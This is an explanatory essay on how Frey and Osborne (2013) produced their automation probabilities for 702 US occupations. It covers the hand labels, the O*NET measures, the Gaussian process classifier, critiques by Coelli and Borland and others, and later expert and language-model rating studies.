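# The Frey and Osborne (2013) automation probabilities: how they were made, why they cluster near 0 and 1, and what the 47% figure means

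## Stating what is to be estimated

*The Future of Employment* (2013) gave each of 702 US occupations a probability of "computerisation", meaning automation of the job with computer-controlled equipment, including robots. It was written by Carl Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Martin School and Maike Osborne of Oxford's Department of Engineering Science, who published it as Michael A. Osborne. The paper is best known for its figure of 47%, the share of US employment in occupations that Frey and Osborne rated as high risk. The journal version is Frey and Osborne's *The future of employment* (2016).

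A task is a piece of work, such as checking an invoice. *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) defines it more exactly as a unit of work activity that produces output. A skill, by contrast, is the capability a worker brings to a task. A job is one worker's post and usually includes many tasks. An occupation is a category of similar jobs, such as "bookkeeping, accounting, and auditing clerks". Machines take over tasks, people keep or lose jobs, and government statistics are grouped by occupation, so anyone quantifying automation has to relate these three levels to one another.

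US agencies classify occupations using a shared system, the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC). The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2010 SOC User Guide* (2010) lists 840 detailed occupations, which are grouped into 461 broad occupations, then 97 minor groups, then 23 major groups. Each detailed occupation has a six-digit code, and the Bureau publishes employment and wages by code.

O*NET, the US Department of Labor's online database, describes what people in each occupation do. According to the National Academies' review of O*NET, its predecessor, the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, covered over 12,000 titles, and trained analysts compiled it by visiting workplaces and by interviewing and watching workers. O*NET also started from analysts' ratings but has since relied on surveys of workers and of experts on each occupation. Every entry includes a free-text list of tasks specific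 to that occupation. Much of the rest is a set of scales that is the same for all occupations. Most scales come in pairs, one for how important an ability or activity is to the job and one for the level of it the job needs. *Measuring Tradable Services and the Task Content of Offshorable Services Jobs* (Jensen and Kletzer, 2010) gives the example of working directly with the public. On a range of 0 to 100, data entry keyers score 43 for importance and 33 for level, and security guards score 74 and 62.

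O*NET's occupations follow the SOC closely, so the codes can link its descriptions of work to counts of workers. Frey and Osborne used the 2010 version of O*NET, which has 903 occupations, some of them narrower than the SOC's. Where several O*NET occupations shared one SOC code, as accountants and auditors do, they took the mean of the O*NET entries. They dropped the codes for which O*NET had no data, which were the "All Other" categories for jobs that fit no other code. That left 702 occupations with 138.44 million jobs and excluded 4.628 million jobs, about 3% of the total. A bigger assumption than leaving out those jobs is that one description fits every worker under a code.

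### From routine tasks to engineering bottlenecks

Frey and Osborne asked "how susceptible are jobs to computerisation?" Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) had already given an influential answer in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. They called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Many nonroutine tasks are easy for people, but nobody can write down how to do them. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote of such knowledge that "we can know more than we can tell". On this account, computers replace people at routine work, whether manual (repetitive assembly) or cognitive (record-keeping). They make people more productive at nonroutine cognitive work such as medical diagnosis, legal writing and persuading, and have little effect on truck driving or cleaning.

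One equation for output, Q, carries the argument:

Q = (R + C)¹⁻ᵝ × Nᵝ

Here R is labour on routine tasks, N is labour on nonroutine tasks, C is computer capital, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Because R and C are added together, a unit of computing does the work of a unit of routine labour, and employers will not pay more for the labour than for the computing. As computing gets cheaper, the routine wage falls. Extra routine input, human or machine, also makes nonroutine work more productive, so workers move towards nonroutine tasks. The record from 1960 to 1998 fits this well. Autor and colleagues set the 1960 average at 50 and found that by 1998 nonroutine interactive work had risen to 62 and routine cognitive work had fallen to 44. These shifts were concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest.

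Two of their examples of nonroutine work were driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting. In October 2010 Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves, and Frey and Osborne took cases like this as proof that the boundary had moved. They attributed the change to data. With enough recorded examples, a learning algorithm can find the pattern by itself, and its developers can use the same examples to check whether it has succeeded. Google, for instance, could check its translation software against United Nations documents, which human experts translate into six languages. Frey and Osborne concluded that, given enough data, it was "largely already technologically possible to automate almost any task" unless the task ran into an engineering bottleneck.

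That is a very strong claim, and it rests on a series of demonstrations. A Symantec system had sorted more than 570,000 legal documents in two days, and IBM's Watson was suggesting treatment plans to oncologists in New York. Each example shows that a machine can do a particular task under particular conditions, but none shows that machines can do "almost any" task. Frey and Osborne also conceded that many of the occupations were still far from fully computerisable.

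In the equation, Frey and Osborne replaced routine labour with labour on any susceptible task and defined N as the sum of labour on three kinds of task: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. They drew this list from the machine-learning and robotics literature and from a workshop at Oxford's engineering department. They treated all other tasks as susceptible to automation, so the forecast depends mostly on this list.

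Robots in 2013 could identify basic shapes but struggled to pick out objects and their properties in cluttered scenes, such as most homes. Handling objects was harder still. A method that worked once tended to fail somewhere among the thousands of slightly different repetitions in a working day, and a robot that dropped something had trouble noticing and correcting the mistake. Engineers also lacked grippers as soft and as sensitive to touch as a hand. Frey and Osborne thought these problems were unlikely to be fully solved within a decade or two.

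Frey and Osborne's argument about creative intelligence was closer to philosophy. They used the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's definition of creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are both novel and valuable. They thought novelty was easy for a program to produce, since the drawing program AARON had already made thousands of line drawings and David Cope's EMI software composed music in many styles. They thought value was harder, because somebody has to state what makes a joke or a painting good before a programmer can encode it, and people disagree about that between cultures and over time. This argument fits poorly with the rest of the paper. If examples can replace rules in driving and translation, they might also replace rules of taste, and Frey and Osborne give no reason why they could not.

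Frey and Osborne argued that social intelligence, which negotiation, persuasion and care all need, was hard to automate because attempts so far had failed. Software could not reliably recognise natural emotion in real time, let alone respond to it sensibly. Even in typed conversation, which should be easier, chat programs had not fooled the judges of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which a judge converses with a program and a person and must tell them apart. Frey and Osborne attributed this to the amount of common sense that people have but find hard to put into words, which is Polanyi's point again. Later systems have made some of these 2013 reasons out of date.

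A bottleneck also depends on how people arrange the work. Kiva Systems, a robotics firm, stuck bar codes on warehouse floors so that its robots could find their way. Building parts of a house in a factory avoids much of the irregularity that makes building sites hard for robots. Frey and Osborne said that the extent of automation would depend partly on such redesign, but the nine O*NET measures they chose to represent the bottlenecks describe jobs as people did them at the time.

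### A method from the offshoring debate

The ideal experiment for measuring a technology's effect on employment would compare two identical closed economies, only one of which gets the technology. An alternative is to test a model on past data, as Autor and colleagues had done. Frey and Osborne could do neither, because industry had not yet adopted most of the technology they had in mind, so its effects could not appear in past data.

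Economists had met the same difficulty with offshoring, the movement of jobs to other, mostly poorer countries. Few service jobs had moved abroad yet, so Blinder (2007), in *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, worked from job descriptions instead. He and a research assistant went through O*NET's entries for 817 occupations and gave each an index out of 100. Occupations that had to be done at a specific place in the United States, such as child care, got 25 or less. Those that could be done anywhere, such as data entry, got 76 or more. In the remaining occupations, workers had to be with their work unit. These got 26 to 50 if the whole unit had to stay in the country and 51 to 75 if it could move, as was the case for most factory workers. The exact number within each band above 25 was a matter of judgement. Depending on the cutoff, he estimated that 22% to 29% of jobs in 2004 were potentially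 offshorable.

Blinder acknowledged that other people may not be able to reproduce such ratings and that an analyst can skew them without noticing. As a check, he hired a human resources professional to rate the occupations independently. The two agreed on whether an occupation was offshorable at all in 587 of 799 cases, or 73%. Blinder reports a kappa of 0.79 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect), but his own formula gives about 0.44 when applied to the counts he prints. Among the 202 occupations that both thought offshorable to some degree, the correlation between their rankings was 0.38. Two careful people using the same database and criteria can therefore differ a good deal, and the 2013 hand labels are judgements of the same sort.

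J. Bradford Jensen and Lori Kletzer tried to use data to determine which work could be offshored. *Tradable Services*, their 2005 working paper, relied on geography. If an activity clusters in a few American cities, firms there are presumably selling it to the rest of the country, and what trades across the country might also trade across borders. Kletzer's 2006 ranking, based on the same principle, put lawyers and judges at 96% tradable and data entry keyers at 7%, results that Blinder called "plainly wrong, if not indeed bizarre". Jensen and Kletzer later acknowledged faults in the measure (manicurists cluster in big cities, but their work can't be done from abroad) and built a second index from eleven O*NET work activities, which ranked data entry keyers seventh from the top. But they had picked the activities, decided whether each counted for or against offshoring, and set the weights,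 so the index still involved a good deal of judgement, now about variables instead of occupations.

Frey and Osborne mistakenly cite the odd placing of lawyers and data entry keyers as a failing of rankings built from O*NET. Those results came from the geographic method. Blinder's work gives better support for their broader complaint. He also tried a purely mechanical O*NET index, and its correlation with his own ratings was 0.16. The index ranked telemarketers 208th of 259 occupations for offshorability, while he ranked them 8th. Nobody designed O*NET's scales to measure whether a job can move abroad or whether a machine can do it.

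Frey and Osborne combined the two approaches. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, and they took the bottleneck measures for all 702 occupations from O*NET. They then trained an algorithm to predict the labels from the measures, hoping that the measures would correct mistakes in the labels. The judgement about automation comes entirely from the labels, because the workers and experts who filled in O*NET's questionnaires described what jobs require, not what a machine could do.

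### Feasibility, adoption, jobs lost and net employment

Suppose engineers build a lorry that drives itself. Technical feasibility means that the lorry can do everything the driver does. Adoption means that haulage firms buy it, which depends on drivers' wages, the price of the lorry and the law. The number of driving jobs lost also depends on how firms reorganise, since some may keep people on for loading or for dealing with customers. Net employment depends on the whole economy, because cheaper freight lowers prices, people spend the savings on something else, and other firms hire.

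These quantities can differ widely. Blinder had earlier guessed that 28 to 42 million American service jobs were potentially offshorable, while Forrester Research, a consultancy, expected about 3.4 million to move offshore by 2015. The two figures differ roughly tenfold but are compatible, because a job that could move offshore would not necessarily do so by then.

Frey and Osborne set out to estimate whether it was technically feasible for machines to do all the work of an occupation. They wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out future wages, capital prices and labour shortages, though they knew these matter. Eighteenth-century cotton spinning, for example, mechanised first in Britain, where labour was expensive relative to machines. They also left out regulation and political resistance, at a time when California and Nevada were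 still changing their laws to allow driverless cars. The scores don't reflect machines that take over part of a job and free the worker for other tasks. They also exclude new jobs, since the estimate applies to the mix of jobs that existed in 2010, even though Frey and Osborne accepted that job creation had historically outweighed job destruction. They defended leaving out wages by arguing that labour is the scarce factor and will become more expensive relative to capital, which will eventually make automation profitable. This may well be right in the long run, but it is not much help in predicting what will happen in a particular decade.

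Frey and Osborne sometimes went beyond feasibility. They suggested reading the probabilities as "a rough timeline", with high-scoring occupations going relatively soon, and wrote that most transport and logistics workers were "likely to be substituted by computer capital". These claims about adoption and jobs can't be derived from their method, which includes no dates or prices.

The time horizon is also loose. Frey and Osborne wrote of "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", which is nearly word for word Blinder's phrase of 2007. But Blinder was assuming steady improvement in telephones, video calls and other technology already in use, whereas the 2013 estimate relies on technology then in its early stages. An estimate of feasibility with no firm date is hard to prove wrong. A lorry driver still at work today does not refute it, because self-driving lorries may exist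 but be too expensive or illegal. Evidence against it would have to show that machines can do a bottleneck task well, or that they still cannot do a non-bottleneck task after years of effort and with plenty of data.

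## Labelling seventy occupations by hand

In early 2013 Oxford's engineering department hosted a workshop on "Machines and Employment", where participants discussed which of a wide range of tasks machines could do. Frey and Osborne drew on this discussion when they and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 of the 702 occupations. They gave an occupation 1 if they thought it could be automated and 0 if they did not.

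They labelled each occupation by "eyeballing" (their word) its job description and task list in O*NET. They asked whether, if big data was available, the job's tasks could be specified well enough for "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" to do them. A 1 meant that they considered every task automatable. They allowed for simplifying a task first, as prefabrication simplifies building work, and labelled only the occupations they were most confident about.

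The question concerns equipment that existed in 2013 and has no time horizon. Frey and Osborne introduced "a decade or two" only when they interpreted the scores. The labellers gave taxi drivers a 1, even though no car on sale in 2013 could drive itself around a city or help a passenger with luggage. They presumably counted prototypes or looked some years ahead, but the paper has no rule for either.

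The paper's appendix shows 37 ones and 33 zeros. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, sorted the 70 occupations into the routine and nonroutine categories of Autor and colleagues:

| Type of work | Got a 1 | Got a 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine cognitive | 9 (cashiers, paralegals, file clerks) | 0 |
| Routine manual | 10 (taxi drivers, sewing machine operators) | 1 (plumbers) |
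| Nonroutine cognitive | 13 (accountants, loan officers, technical writers) | 24 (registered nurses, lawyers, physicists) |
| Nonroutine manual | 5 (dishwashers, fast-food cooks) | 8 (waiters, childcare workers, hunters and trappers) |

Nineteen of the 20 routine occupations got a 1, and 32 of the 50 nonroutine ones got a 0, so the older theory would have predicted 51 of the 70 labels. Most of what was new in 2013 was in the labels for drivers and for the 18 nonroutine occupations that got a 1. Coelli and Borland count drivers as routine because they sort occupations by broad group, but Autor and colleagues had used driving as an example of nonroutine work.

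The labellers gave one of their zeros to a leftover category, "Healthcare Practitioners and Technical Workers, All Other", which is a strange choice because they were labelling only the occupations they were surest of.

### Where judgement enters

Frey and Osborne relied on judgement at three points before any calculation. They named the bottlenecks, chose the O*NET variables to represent them and, with the machine-learning researchers, assigned the labels.

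Frey and Osborne explained the bottlenecks at some length but said little about the variables. Coelli and Borland counted 246 standard scales in O*NET, of which Frey and Osborne used nine. For creative intelligence, they used originality and knowledge of the fine arts, but writing, design or complex problem-solving would have been reasonable choices too.

The labellers worked from O*NET's task lists and not from these scales, so the scales can be used to check whether the labels fit the bottlenecks. Coelli and Borland did this by comparing the average scores of the two groups of occupations. Occupations labelled 1 scored about 1.0 point lower on originality, 0.9 lower on social perceptiveness and 1.1 lower on assisting and caring for others (the average over all 70 was close to 3 on each). The two groups barely differed on finger dexterity and cramped work spaces. Occupations labelled 1 scored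 slightly higher on manual dexterity, though within the margin of error. The labellers evidently treated creative and social demands as obstacles to automation, but not skill with the hands. For example, sewing machine operators, sheet metal workers and assemblers of electronic equipment all got a 1.

Coelli and Borland conclude that the labels are inconsistent with Frey and Osborne's own theory. The labels may be defensible if the labellers took the theory to be about clutter and irregular objects, since factories have less of both than homes or building sites. But in that case, finger and manual dexterity were poor variables to choose.

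### Who the labellers were

Frey and Osborne do not state how many people labelled the occupations, how often the labellers disagreed or how they settled disagreements, so readers can't tell which labels were unanimous and which were closely contested. Frey and Osborne thank 15 people for suggestions, including economists and philosophers, but don't say whether any of them assigned labels.

Nothing in the 2013 paper supports the later claim that 70 machine-learning experts took part in the labelling. Brandes and Wattenhofer made this claim in *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box* (2016), and Stephany and Lorenz repeated it in *The Future of Employment Revisited* (2021), citing them. The number most likely comes from a mix-up with the 70 occupations. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), the computer scientist Toby Walsh described the labellers as a "small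 group" of economists and machine-learning researchers, which sounds more plausible.

Osborne and Frey (2018) later gave a somewhat different account in *Automation and the future of work*. They wrote that they had gathered a group of experts and asked them whether each task in the 70 occupations was automatable. In the 2013 version, Frey and Osborne did the labelling alongside the researchers, and the question was about all of an occupation's tasks together. The two accounts can be reconciled, since nobody can properly apply the every-task rule without thinking about each task. But O*NET has some 20,000 task descriptions, or about 22 per occupation, so assessing the 70 occupations task by task would have required roughly 1,500 judgements. That is hard to reconcile with "eyeballing", and the 2013 paper reports only the 70 final labels.

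### Three choices and their alternatives

A yes/no label is quick to assign, and the classifier needs data in that form, but a 0 can hide large differences. Under the every-task rule, an occupation gets a 0 whether machines could do all but one of its tasks or none of them, so waiters and clergy get the same label. A 1 is a very strong claim because it covers every task. O*NET lists 17 tasks for accountants and auditors, and someone who was 97% sure about each of them, with independent doubts, should be only about 60% sure about all 17. Graded labels would have preserved such differences. They would also have changed the results, since Stephany and Lorenz found that yes/no labels put a much higher share of jobs at risk.

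Labelling whole occupations saves work and fits the employment statistics, but it hides the reasons for each label. Brandes and Wattenhofer tried to recover those reasons by calculating task probabilities that would average out to each occupation's published score while staying similar for similar tasks. For judges, whose score was 0.40, this produced a probability of 1 for writing decisions on cases and 0 for researching legal issues and writing opinions on them. It's hard to believe that a machine could do the first task perfectly and the second not at all. The data don't include the labellers' views about particular tasks, so the calculation couldn't use them.

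Frey and Osborne argued that labelling only the occupations they were sure about reduced the risk of subjective bias. It probably reduced careless mistakes, but confident people can still share a bias, and clear cases give little guidance on doubtful ones. The 53% share of occupations labelled 1 is also uninformative, because the labellers chose which occupations to include. If they had drawn the 70 at random, that share would have been an estimate for all 702 occupations, give or take about 12 percentage points, and a useful check on the classifier. But they would have had to label occupations they were unsure about, so individual labels would have been less reliable. A random sample looks better for estimating a total, while using only clear cases is defensible if the aim is just to teach an algorithm what clear examples look like.

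### Disputed labels

Coelli and Borland's main example of a bad label is the 1 for accountants and auditors. The O*NET tasks for this occupation include interviewing workers to check compliance with the law, recommending changes in a company's operations, developing record-keeping systems and finding out whether employees understand the organisation's objectives. Under the every-task rule, a single task that a machine can't do makes the label 0. Coelli and Borland also argued that interpreting information was usually thought to be beyond AI. The labellers were supposed to judge the equipment of 2013, and for that year the 1 is hard to defend, although the point about interpretation has dated because language models now do a great deal of it.

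Coelli and Borland raise a more general objection to the phrase "conditional on the availability of big data". They point out that gathering information is itself a large part of many jobs, so the labellers were assuming that some of the work was already done. Of the 13 nonroutine cognitive occupations labelled 1, 12 score average or above on O*NET's scales for "getting information". The objection is right if the phrase meant that all the relevant facts would already be in a database. If it meant examples for training an algorithm, such as thousands of past insurance claims, somebody would still have to collect the facts of each new claim, and the labellers should have counted that as a task. The wording allows both readings, and the labellers may not all have read it the same way.

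Coelli and Borland also suspect that technologists overestimate technology, much as studies have found that surgeons overrate their own treatments. They have no evidence about these labellers, but the suspicion could be tested on other experts.

Frey and Osborne argued that their hand labels did not have to be perfect. They treated each label as a noisy measurement of an unknown truth, and expected the classifier to correct errors by comparing an occupation with similar ones. Their example was waiters, whom the experts had considered non-automatable but the algorithm classed as automatable. They wrote that Eatsa, a restaurant chain with no waiters, proved the algorithm right in 2016. This is weak evidence, because Eatsa showed only that one kind of restaurant can manage without waiters, which cafeterias had shown long before.

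The defence works for isolated mistakes but not for a mistake about a whole family of occupations. If the labellers had wrongly given file clerks a 0, the 1s given to data entry keyers and credit clerks would have raised the file clerks' score. But accountants, credit analysts, loan officers, insurance underwriters and tax examiners all got a 1. If the labellers overrated machines at financial work in general, the classifier would have learned that mistake as a pattern and applied it to the financial occupations that nobody had labelled. And when the classifier contradicts a label, the data can't show whether it has corrected a mistake or missed something unusual about the occupation that the labellers had noticed.

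### Asking more people

In early 2017 Walsh asked much larger groups about the same 70 occupations. He surveyed 200 authors from two AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and several hundred readers of an article on The Conversation, a news site that publishes writing by academics. Respondents saw ten occupations at a time, each with a link to a description, and marked the ones they thought were at risk of automation within two decades. The survey began with the occupations to which Frey and Osborne's classifier had given probabilities closest to 0 or 1, so that the easiest cases came first.

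| Group | Number of people | Average number of occupations at risk, out of 70 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 101 | 29.0 | 10.1 |
| AI experts | 200 | 31.1 | 10.8 |
| Non-experts | 473 | 36.5 | 10.9 |

The experts therefore marked six to eight fewer occupations than the 37 marked by the original labellers. The gap would probably have been wider if both groups had answered the same question at the same time. The experts used a looser standard, "at risk within two decades" rather than "existing equipment can do every task", and they answered four years later, after much progress in machine learning.

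The experts were more cautious than the public, which counts against the idea that technologists in general exaggerate. The non-experts' median was exactly 37, but we shouldn't read much into that, because the article that recruited them had introduced Frey and Osborne's study. Walsh also found that people who expected human-level AI later marked fewer occupations, so answers about jobs such as bus driver or paralegal partly reflect people's forecasts for AI as a whole.

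Judging by the survey's standard deviations, a typical expert's count differed from the average by about ten occupations, so 37 was well within the normal range of individual opinion. A different small group in Oxford could easily have marked 25. Walsh reports only totals, however, so we can't tell whether two experts who each marked 30 occupations marked the same ones.

Stephany and Lorenz asked 35 Austrian experts, 21 from machine learning and AI and 14 from other industries, about the country's 100 most common occupations. For each occupation, the experts answered yes or no to whether technology would replace its characteristic tasks "to a significant degree" within ten years. At least three quarters of them agreed on only 45 of the 100. The 2013 labellers may have avoided most of this disagreement by choosing the occupations they were surest about, but the classifier then had to score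 the occupations on which experts tend to split.

In *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence* (2019), Duckworth, Graham and the same Osborne changed all three of the choices discussed above. They asked about tasks, used a graded scale, and chose 70 occupations to be representative of the O*NET data, with a preference for large and familiar ones. Only about a dozen of these were also among the 70 labelled in 2013. The 156 experts saw the five most important tasks of each occupation and answered the question "Do you believe that technology exists today that could automate these tasks?" They could answer 1 (not automatable today), 2 (mostly not), 3 (mostly, with a human still needed), 4 (completely) or "unsure".

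The experts gave 4,599 ratings, or roughly 13 per task. Duckworth and colleagues combined the ratings with a statistical method that gives more weight to experts who tend to agree with the others. This method assumes that a rater who often disagrees is more likely to be wrong, which may not be true. It also pushes the combined ratings closer to 1 and 4 than a plain average would. The experts rated their own confidence at 68 out of 100 on average.

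Duckworth and colleagues then trained a model on the ratings, as Frey and Osborne had done with the labels, and estimated scores for all of O*NET's roughly 2,000 work activities. The average was 2.65. Even the highest-scoring broad occupational groups, production (3.40) and office support (3.30), fell between "mostly" and "completely" automatable. Averaging pulls scores towards the middle, but the result still suggests that the 2013 labellers would have given fewer 1s if they had applied the every-task rule strictly.

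Ratings of representative tasks were also hard to predict. The best model came within half a point of the experts' combined rating 64.5% of the time, compared with 57.5% for guessing the overall average every time. Skill in programming and in technology design was among the strongest signs that an activity was not automatable, which bears on the experts' impartiality. Duckworth and colleagues remarked that their respondents were either relatively safe from automation or wrongly believed they were.

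### Agreement between raters in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now often use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to do the rating. Most recent ratings concern "exposure", roughly how much AI could help with or take over a task, which is a weaker condition than full automation. They still show how far careful raters can diverge when given identical instructions.

Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, had nine models rate 44 tasks in each of 25 British occupational groups. The models estimated how likely it was that generative AI would cut the time for a task by at least a quarter. Their rankings were similar, with correlations between any two models of 0.74 to 0.92, where 1 would be an identical order. But the share of British jobs with a score above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% with one model to 38% with another. When the researchers raised the time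 saving from a quarter to half for one model, the share above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%, though the order hardly changed.

Other studies found similar results, with some exceptions. Eight models in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) agreed only moderately on levels. For two pairs of older and newer versions of the same model, scores for whole roles correlated at 0.54 and 0.36, compared with 0.68 for two current models from different companies. But in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), three models with the same instructions rated 17,951 occupation-task pairs, and each rated between 42.8% and 43.9% of them zero. Levels can evidently match when the instructions are precise enough or the models are similar enough.

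Comparisons between people and AI models are smaller. In the *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), AI and human ratings of 98 O*NET tasks had a correlation of 0.75 and a rank correlation of 0.82. In *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026), seven people and one model rated how closely 50 pairs of robot capabilities and human abilities were related, on a scale from 0 to 4. The people's ratings averaged 0.47 points below the model's on the seven pairs it rated highest, and above the model's on the rest.

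If this pattern also holds for the 2013 labellers, their sense of which occupations are more automatable is more reliable than the number of occupations they labelled 1. They could judge cashiers more automatable than nurses without deciding how automatable an occupation must be to get a 1. Raters differ most on that cut-off, and the 47% figure depends on it.

More raters would help only up to a point. Henseke and colleagues estimate that averaging the ratings of nine models raises their reliability from 0.75 to 0.96, but they stress that averaging cannot remove an error that all the raters share. The models were probably all trained on the same published writing about which jobs AI threatens, and that writing very likely includes Frey and Osborne's study.

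## Turning nine job measures into a probability

Frey and Osborne used the 70 occupations they had already labelled to score all 702, including those 70, with nine O*NET measures as stand-ins for the three bottlenecks.

| Bottleneck | O*NET measure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity | Precise finger movements for handling or assembling very small objects |
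| | Manual dexterity | Quick hand and arm movements for grasping, moving or assembling objects |
| | Cramped work space, awkward positions | How often the job puts the worker in tight spaces |
| Creative intelligence | Originality | Having unusual or clever ideas, or finding creative solutions |
| | Fine arts | Knowing the theory and technique of music, dance, drama, visual art and sculpture |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness | Noticing how other people react and understanding why |
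| | Negotiation | Bringing people together and settling their differences |
| | Persuasion | Getting people to change their minds or behaviour |
| | Assisting and caring for others | Giving personal help, medical attention or emotional support |

For eight of the nine measures, Frey and Osborne used O*NET's "level" rating instead of its "importance" rating. The level scale gives examples of what a worker must be able to do, and a machine taking over the job would have to do the same. For manual dexterity, the low example is screwing a light bulb into a socket, the medium one is packing oranges in crates as quickly as possible, and the high one is performing open-heart surgery.

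"Cramped work space" has no level because it describes working conditions rather than an ability. O*NET records how often a job involves such conditions, and Frey and Osborne used this to measure how unstructured the work is. The measure is rough because it can miss clutter, which was the problem for robots in 2013. Most homes are cluttered, but cleaners rarely have to work in cramped spaces.

The examples on the level scale also rank tasks by how hard they are for people, and the order may be different for machines. A robot in 2013 might have handled oranges on a packing line more easily than a light bulb in an unfamiliar living room.

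### From nine numbers to a latent score

Each occupation's nine measures define a point, x, in a nine-dimensional space. Frey and Osborne assumed that every point has a latent score, f(x), which can be any number, positive or negative. They described this score as a continuous "automatability" variable. The higher it is, the more likely the occupation is to have the label 1.

The simplest choice for f is a weighted sum of the nine measures, which gives a standard method called logistic regression. An extra point of originality then changes f by the same amount in every job. Frey and Osborne tried logistic regression but preferred a Gaussian process, which can represent curves and interactions. For example, originality might matter only in jobs that need little persuasion.

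A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. For any set of occupations, it gives a joint normal distribution for their latent scores, so a mean and a covariance are enough to specify it. Frey and Osborne set the mean to zero everywhere, so every occupation has a probability of one half before the classifier is trained on any labels.

The covariance determines how closely the scores of two occupations move together. Frey and Osborne chose the squared-exponential form. As Perkio, in *The Future of Work*, writes it, the covariance between occupations x and x′ is

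k(x, x′) = γ² exp(−½ Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)² / ℓᵢ²)

Perkio's work was an Oxford student project supervised by Osborne, and it reused the 70 labels. In the formula, γ² is the variance of the latent score before any labels are used. The sum runs over the measures, and ℓᵢ is the "lengthscale" of measure i, roughly the distance over which occupations stop resembling each other. If two occupations have identical measures, their latent scores have a correlation of 1. If they differ on a single measure, the correlation is 0.61 at one lengthscale and 0.14 at two.

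In a version with only two measures, Perkio estimated a lengthscale of 7.4 points for originality, on a scale of 0 to 100. Two occupations 15 points apart on originality but otherwise alike would then have a correlation of only 0.13, so knowing the label of one would help little in predicting the other's. Differences also add up across measures, and occupations that differ by one lengthscale on each of nine measures have a correlation of about 0.01. Many combinations of scores can therefore have little correlation with any of the 70 labelled occupations.

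The model needs values for γ and the lengthscales. Perkio used the values that make the observed labels most probable, which is common practice. *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes* (Williams and Barber, 1998), an early paper on the method, averages over many possible values instead. Averaging seems safer here because only 70 labels can't determine nine lengthscales very precisely.

The classifier then updates the distribution using the labels. If the labels were measurements of f, it could do this with an exact formula. But a label of 1 indicates only that f is probably above zero, not how far above. The updated distribution is therefore lopsided instead of normal, and the classifier has to approximate it.

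Frey and Osborne used an algorithm called expectation propagation, which approximates the effect of each label with a normal curve. For each of the 70 labelled occupations in turn, the algorithm replaces that occupation's curve with the label's exact effect, calculates the mean and variance of the result, and fits a new curve that reproduces them. It repeats the cycle until the curves stop changing.

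A simpler alternative, Laplace's method, centres the approximation on the single most probable set of latent scores. Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, explain that this works less well because the most probable set stays close to zero even when most of the probability lies further out, so the predictions are too close to 0.5. Perkio used Laplace's method because it was easier to program. That choice is probably one reason the scores in that project's list run only from 0.13 to 0.86.

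The 2013 paper's printed formula for the mean latent score mistakenly uses the labels (0 or 1) instead of the estimated latent scores of the labelled occupations. Kuss and Rasmussen give the correct version. The printed formula would give registered nurses, who are labelled 0, a latent mean of 0 and hence a probability of 0.5. Many of the published scores are close to 0, so the mistake must be in the write-up and not in the calculation.

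### From a latent score to a probability

The logistic function converts the latent score into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−f))

A latent score of −3 gives a probability of about 0.05, a score of 0 gives 0.5, and a score of 3 gives about 0.95. The 0.7 cut-off for "high risk" corresponds to a latent score of about 0.85.

For each occupation, the classifier produces a mean and a variance for the latent score f, rather than a single value. The published probability is the average of the logistic function over all the values f might take. This averaging pulls probabilities towards 0.5. If the mean is 3, for example, P is already close to 1, so values of f below 3 lower the average more than values above 3 raise it.

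There is no exact formula for the average, but there is a good approximation:

P ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−m / √(1 + πv/8)))

Here m is the mean and v is the variance. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives the formula by replacing the logistic function with a cumulative normal curve that has the same slope at zero, because that curve can be averaged exactly. The last step converts the result back to logistic form. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) notes that this step isn't necessary but makes the approximation more accurate in practice.

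| Mean latent score | Variance 0 | Variance 1 | Variance 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An occupation with a mean latent score of 1 would thus count as high risk if the variance were zero, but not if it were 9. Frey and Osborne published the averaged probabilities without the variances, so a reader can't tell whether a probability of 0.80 came from a moderate latent score with plenty of evidence behind it or a very high one with little.

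### A small invented case

Suppose that originality is the only measure and that there are just two labelled occupations. Clerks have an originality of 30 and the label 1, and designers have an originality of 60 and the label 0. Let the lengthscale be 10 and the variance before labelling 9. The classifier would then give new occupations these probabilities:

| Originality of the new occupation | Probability of label 1 |
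|---|---|
| 30 | 0.77 |
| 40 | 0.62 |
| 45 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 0.23 |
| 90 | 0.50 |

A new occupation with exactly the clerks' originality gets a probability of only 0.77, because a single label is weak evidence about how high the latent score is. If a second occupation with an originality of 30 also had the label 1, the probability would rise to 0.85. Probabilities near 0 or 1 require several similar occupations with the same label, or a latent function that varies more than this one.

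The new occupations at 45 and 90 both get 0.50. At 45 the two opposite labels have equal influence and cancel out. At 90 the new occupation is three lengthscales from the designers and six from the clerks, so neither label has much effect and the probability returns to its starting value of 0.5. The Gaussian process does not assume that the trend between clerks and designers continues beyond them. Logistic regression does, so it would rate the occupation at 90 as even harder to automate than design, as most people would expect of a job that needs even more originality.

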